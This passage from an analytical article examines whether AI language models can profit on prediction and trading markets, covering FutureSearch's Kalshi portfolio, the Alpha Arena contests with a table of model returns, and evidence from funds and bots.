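The same run included a second Kalshi contract on the US taking control of part of Greenland before 2027, priced at 15%. If the two contracts had identical rules, a trader could have bought "no" on the first for 59 cents and "yes" on the second for 15 cents, and received a dollar whatever happened. Traders are unlikely to miss a riskless profit of 26 cents on one of Kalshi's busier topics. The rules or the recorded prices probably differed, and the 31-point edge may have come from that difference.

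FutureSearch hoped for a clear signal within a month or two. Detecting even a real 10-cent edge on Kalshi after costs takes about 156 independent bets, and the portfolio had 24, several of them correlated.

The company has made real trades too. Schwarz said it had made hundreds and listed them on its website, and that its profitability "fluctuates wildly at a low sample size". He also argued that an AI that moves the price at all is outperforming the crowd. But any purchase can move a price, as the random trades on Manifold did. In *Find Profitable Prediction Market Trades*, FutureSearch advises customers to use its forecasts to find questions worth researching further, and not to trade on the forecasts automatically. If a customer profited that way, it would show what a person can do with an AI assistant.

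Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions* is another company's account of its own model, which beat every other language model in its test on Brier score, calibration and profit. A model can beat other models without beating the market price. Even the best of the five models in the Prophet Arena table lost money.

### Alpha Arena

In public contests, the organizer announces the entrants before anyone knows the results, so losing systems stay in the record. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes one such contest, Alpha Arena, in which the American AI lab Nof1 gives language models real money to trade without human help and shows their gains and losses publicly.

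In the first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade crypto futures. Nof1 said in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that the models would get only numerical market data and no news, and that it did not expect any of them to do well. The season was therefore mainly a test of weak-form efficiency, and it did not test reading, which is what language models do best.

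A second contest, season 1.5, had eight models trade stocks and ended on 3 December 2025. The podcast Limitless reported a total stake of $320,000, which would be enough for four accounts of $10,000 per model.

The table combines the closing balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* with figures from the news site Aigazine for five of the eight models in the later season, taken shortly after that season ended. Aigazine's figures are less reliable because the site does not explain how they relate to the several accounts.

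| Developer | Model in season 1 | Return | Model in season 1.5 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Max | +22.3% | Qwen3 Max | −40.5% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | +4.9% | DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | −40.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −42.0% | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −45.5% | – | – |
| xAI | Grok | −57.9% | Grok 4.20 | +11.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | −58.7% | GPT-5.1 | −10.9% |
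| Moonshot AI | – | – | Kimi K2 Thinking | −36.2% |
| None | No trading | 0% | No trading | 0% |

An account that never traded would have come third in the first season. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports a loss of 63% for OpenAI's model instead of 59%. ForkLog took its balances from the founder's post and noted that the contest's website showed lower balances.

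The six models in the first season ended with $42,298 of their original $60,000, a loss of about 30%. In an efficient market, a trader with no skill should lose only her trading costs on average. The models could have lost this much even if their forecasts were no worse than guesses, because they could borrow to take larger positions. A model that holds ten times its balance in bitcoin loses half its money when bitcoin falls 5%. If the exchange charges 0.05% of the position to buy and again to sell, buying and selling that position also costs the model 1% of its balance.

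The results of the two seasons suggest that much of the ranking was due to luck. Qwen and DeepSeek took the first two places in crypto and the last two of the five known places in stocks. OpenAI's entrant went from last to second, though with a newer model and in a different market.

Grok's gain of about 12% at the official close won the second season, but it is weak evidence of skill by itself. If a typical account moved up or down by 12% in two weeks, a modest amount compared with losses of 40%, the best of eight models without skill would gain about 17% on average. A contest would need many more seasons, or far less borrowing, to show which model trades well.

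### Funds and bots

Hedge funds have the money and staff to exploit a good forecaster, but they have little reason to publish the results. There seems to be no public audited return for 2025 or 2026 that a fund credits to a language model. Such a figure would be hard to interpret, because funds mix many strategies. Bridgewater published Brier scores for its AIA Forecaster but no trades. Schwarz, who has spoken to several hedge funds, described them as so secretive that outsiders would not learn if one had found a way to profit from better forecasts.

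As an example, he said such a fund might react to breaking news, like a drone strike, by betting on how much bitcoin's price would swing over the next 300 seconds. Its advantage would be judging faster than others whether the news mattered. A language model might be very good at this, but a profit from it would be almost no evidence of whether the same model can forecast an election.

There also seems to be no reliable public estimate of bots' share of trading on Kalshi or Polymarket. An exchange may not know whether a person or a program placed an order. One developer can run fifty accounts, and a person who places orders by hand may be copying a language model. Even a reliable estimate would be weak evidence about AI forecasting, because bots include simple scripts that buy "yes" and "no" together, which takes no forecasting.

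Schwarz thinks the AIs making money on Polymarket mostly post offers on both sides of the market, exploit arbitrage or trade on news before others react, without forecasting better than the crowd. This is an informed opinion, since he sells forecasts but has no access to other traders' accounts. It fits the Polymarket trading records that Akey and colleagues and Saguillo and colleagues studied.

### Checking the records for an edge

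Most of these records omit the forecasts behind the trades, so outsiders cannot check whether combining a forecast with the market price is more accurate than the price alone, or whether later prices move towards the forecast. These are the first two signs of a real edge. FutureSearch's February run is an exception, because the company published all 153 forecasts with Kalshi's prices on the day, so anyone can look up how those prices moved afterwards.

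Trading records should be the best evidence of profit after costs. The pilot by Gu and colleagues made such a profit on $200 over 26 days, which is too short a period to rule out luck. Preseen's account would be evidence of profit on a far larger scale if the exchange's records confirmed it. Alpha Arena shows no consistent profit after costs, and falsifylab's bot made a loss.

A real edge should also be largest in thin markets, but in FutureSearch's simulation the gap between forecast and price averaged 17 points in the eight markets where the full position filled and 11 points in the other sixteen. Part of the difference arose because a larger gap let the simulation accept worse prices and so buy more. The difference is still a reason to suspect that some of the largest gaps were forecasting mistakes, especially since two of the eight markets were the odd Greenland contract and Crockett's.

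The fifth sign is that an edge shrinks as more money follows it. The founder's complaint about rivals is the only direct report of this here from a prediction-market trader, and the amount he was trading may have shrunk his edge as much as the competition did. A bot with $2 million runs out of underpriced contracts even if nobody copies it.

Other evidence on whether prices are becoming harder to beat is mixed. Returns from Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy of trading on news headlines faded, and Kalshi's long-shot bias seemed to weaken. But Asterisk found no recent gain in market accuracy on useful topics, and some AI versions still outscored the price in tests by Gu and colleagues.

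Both trends can occur at once if AI traders correct the most profitable errors first. FutureSearch has published its Kalshi notebook, and anyone can run it on a handful of markets for about $5. At that price, errors in busy markets should disappear quickly, and those that remain will often resemble the SpaceX contract, which had a 39-point gap but only $60 in its order book.
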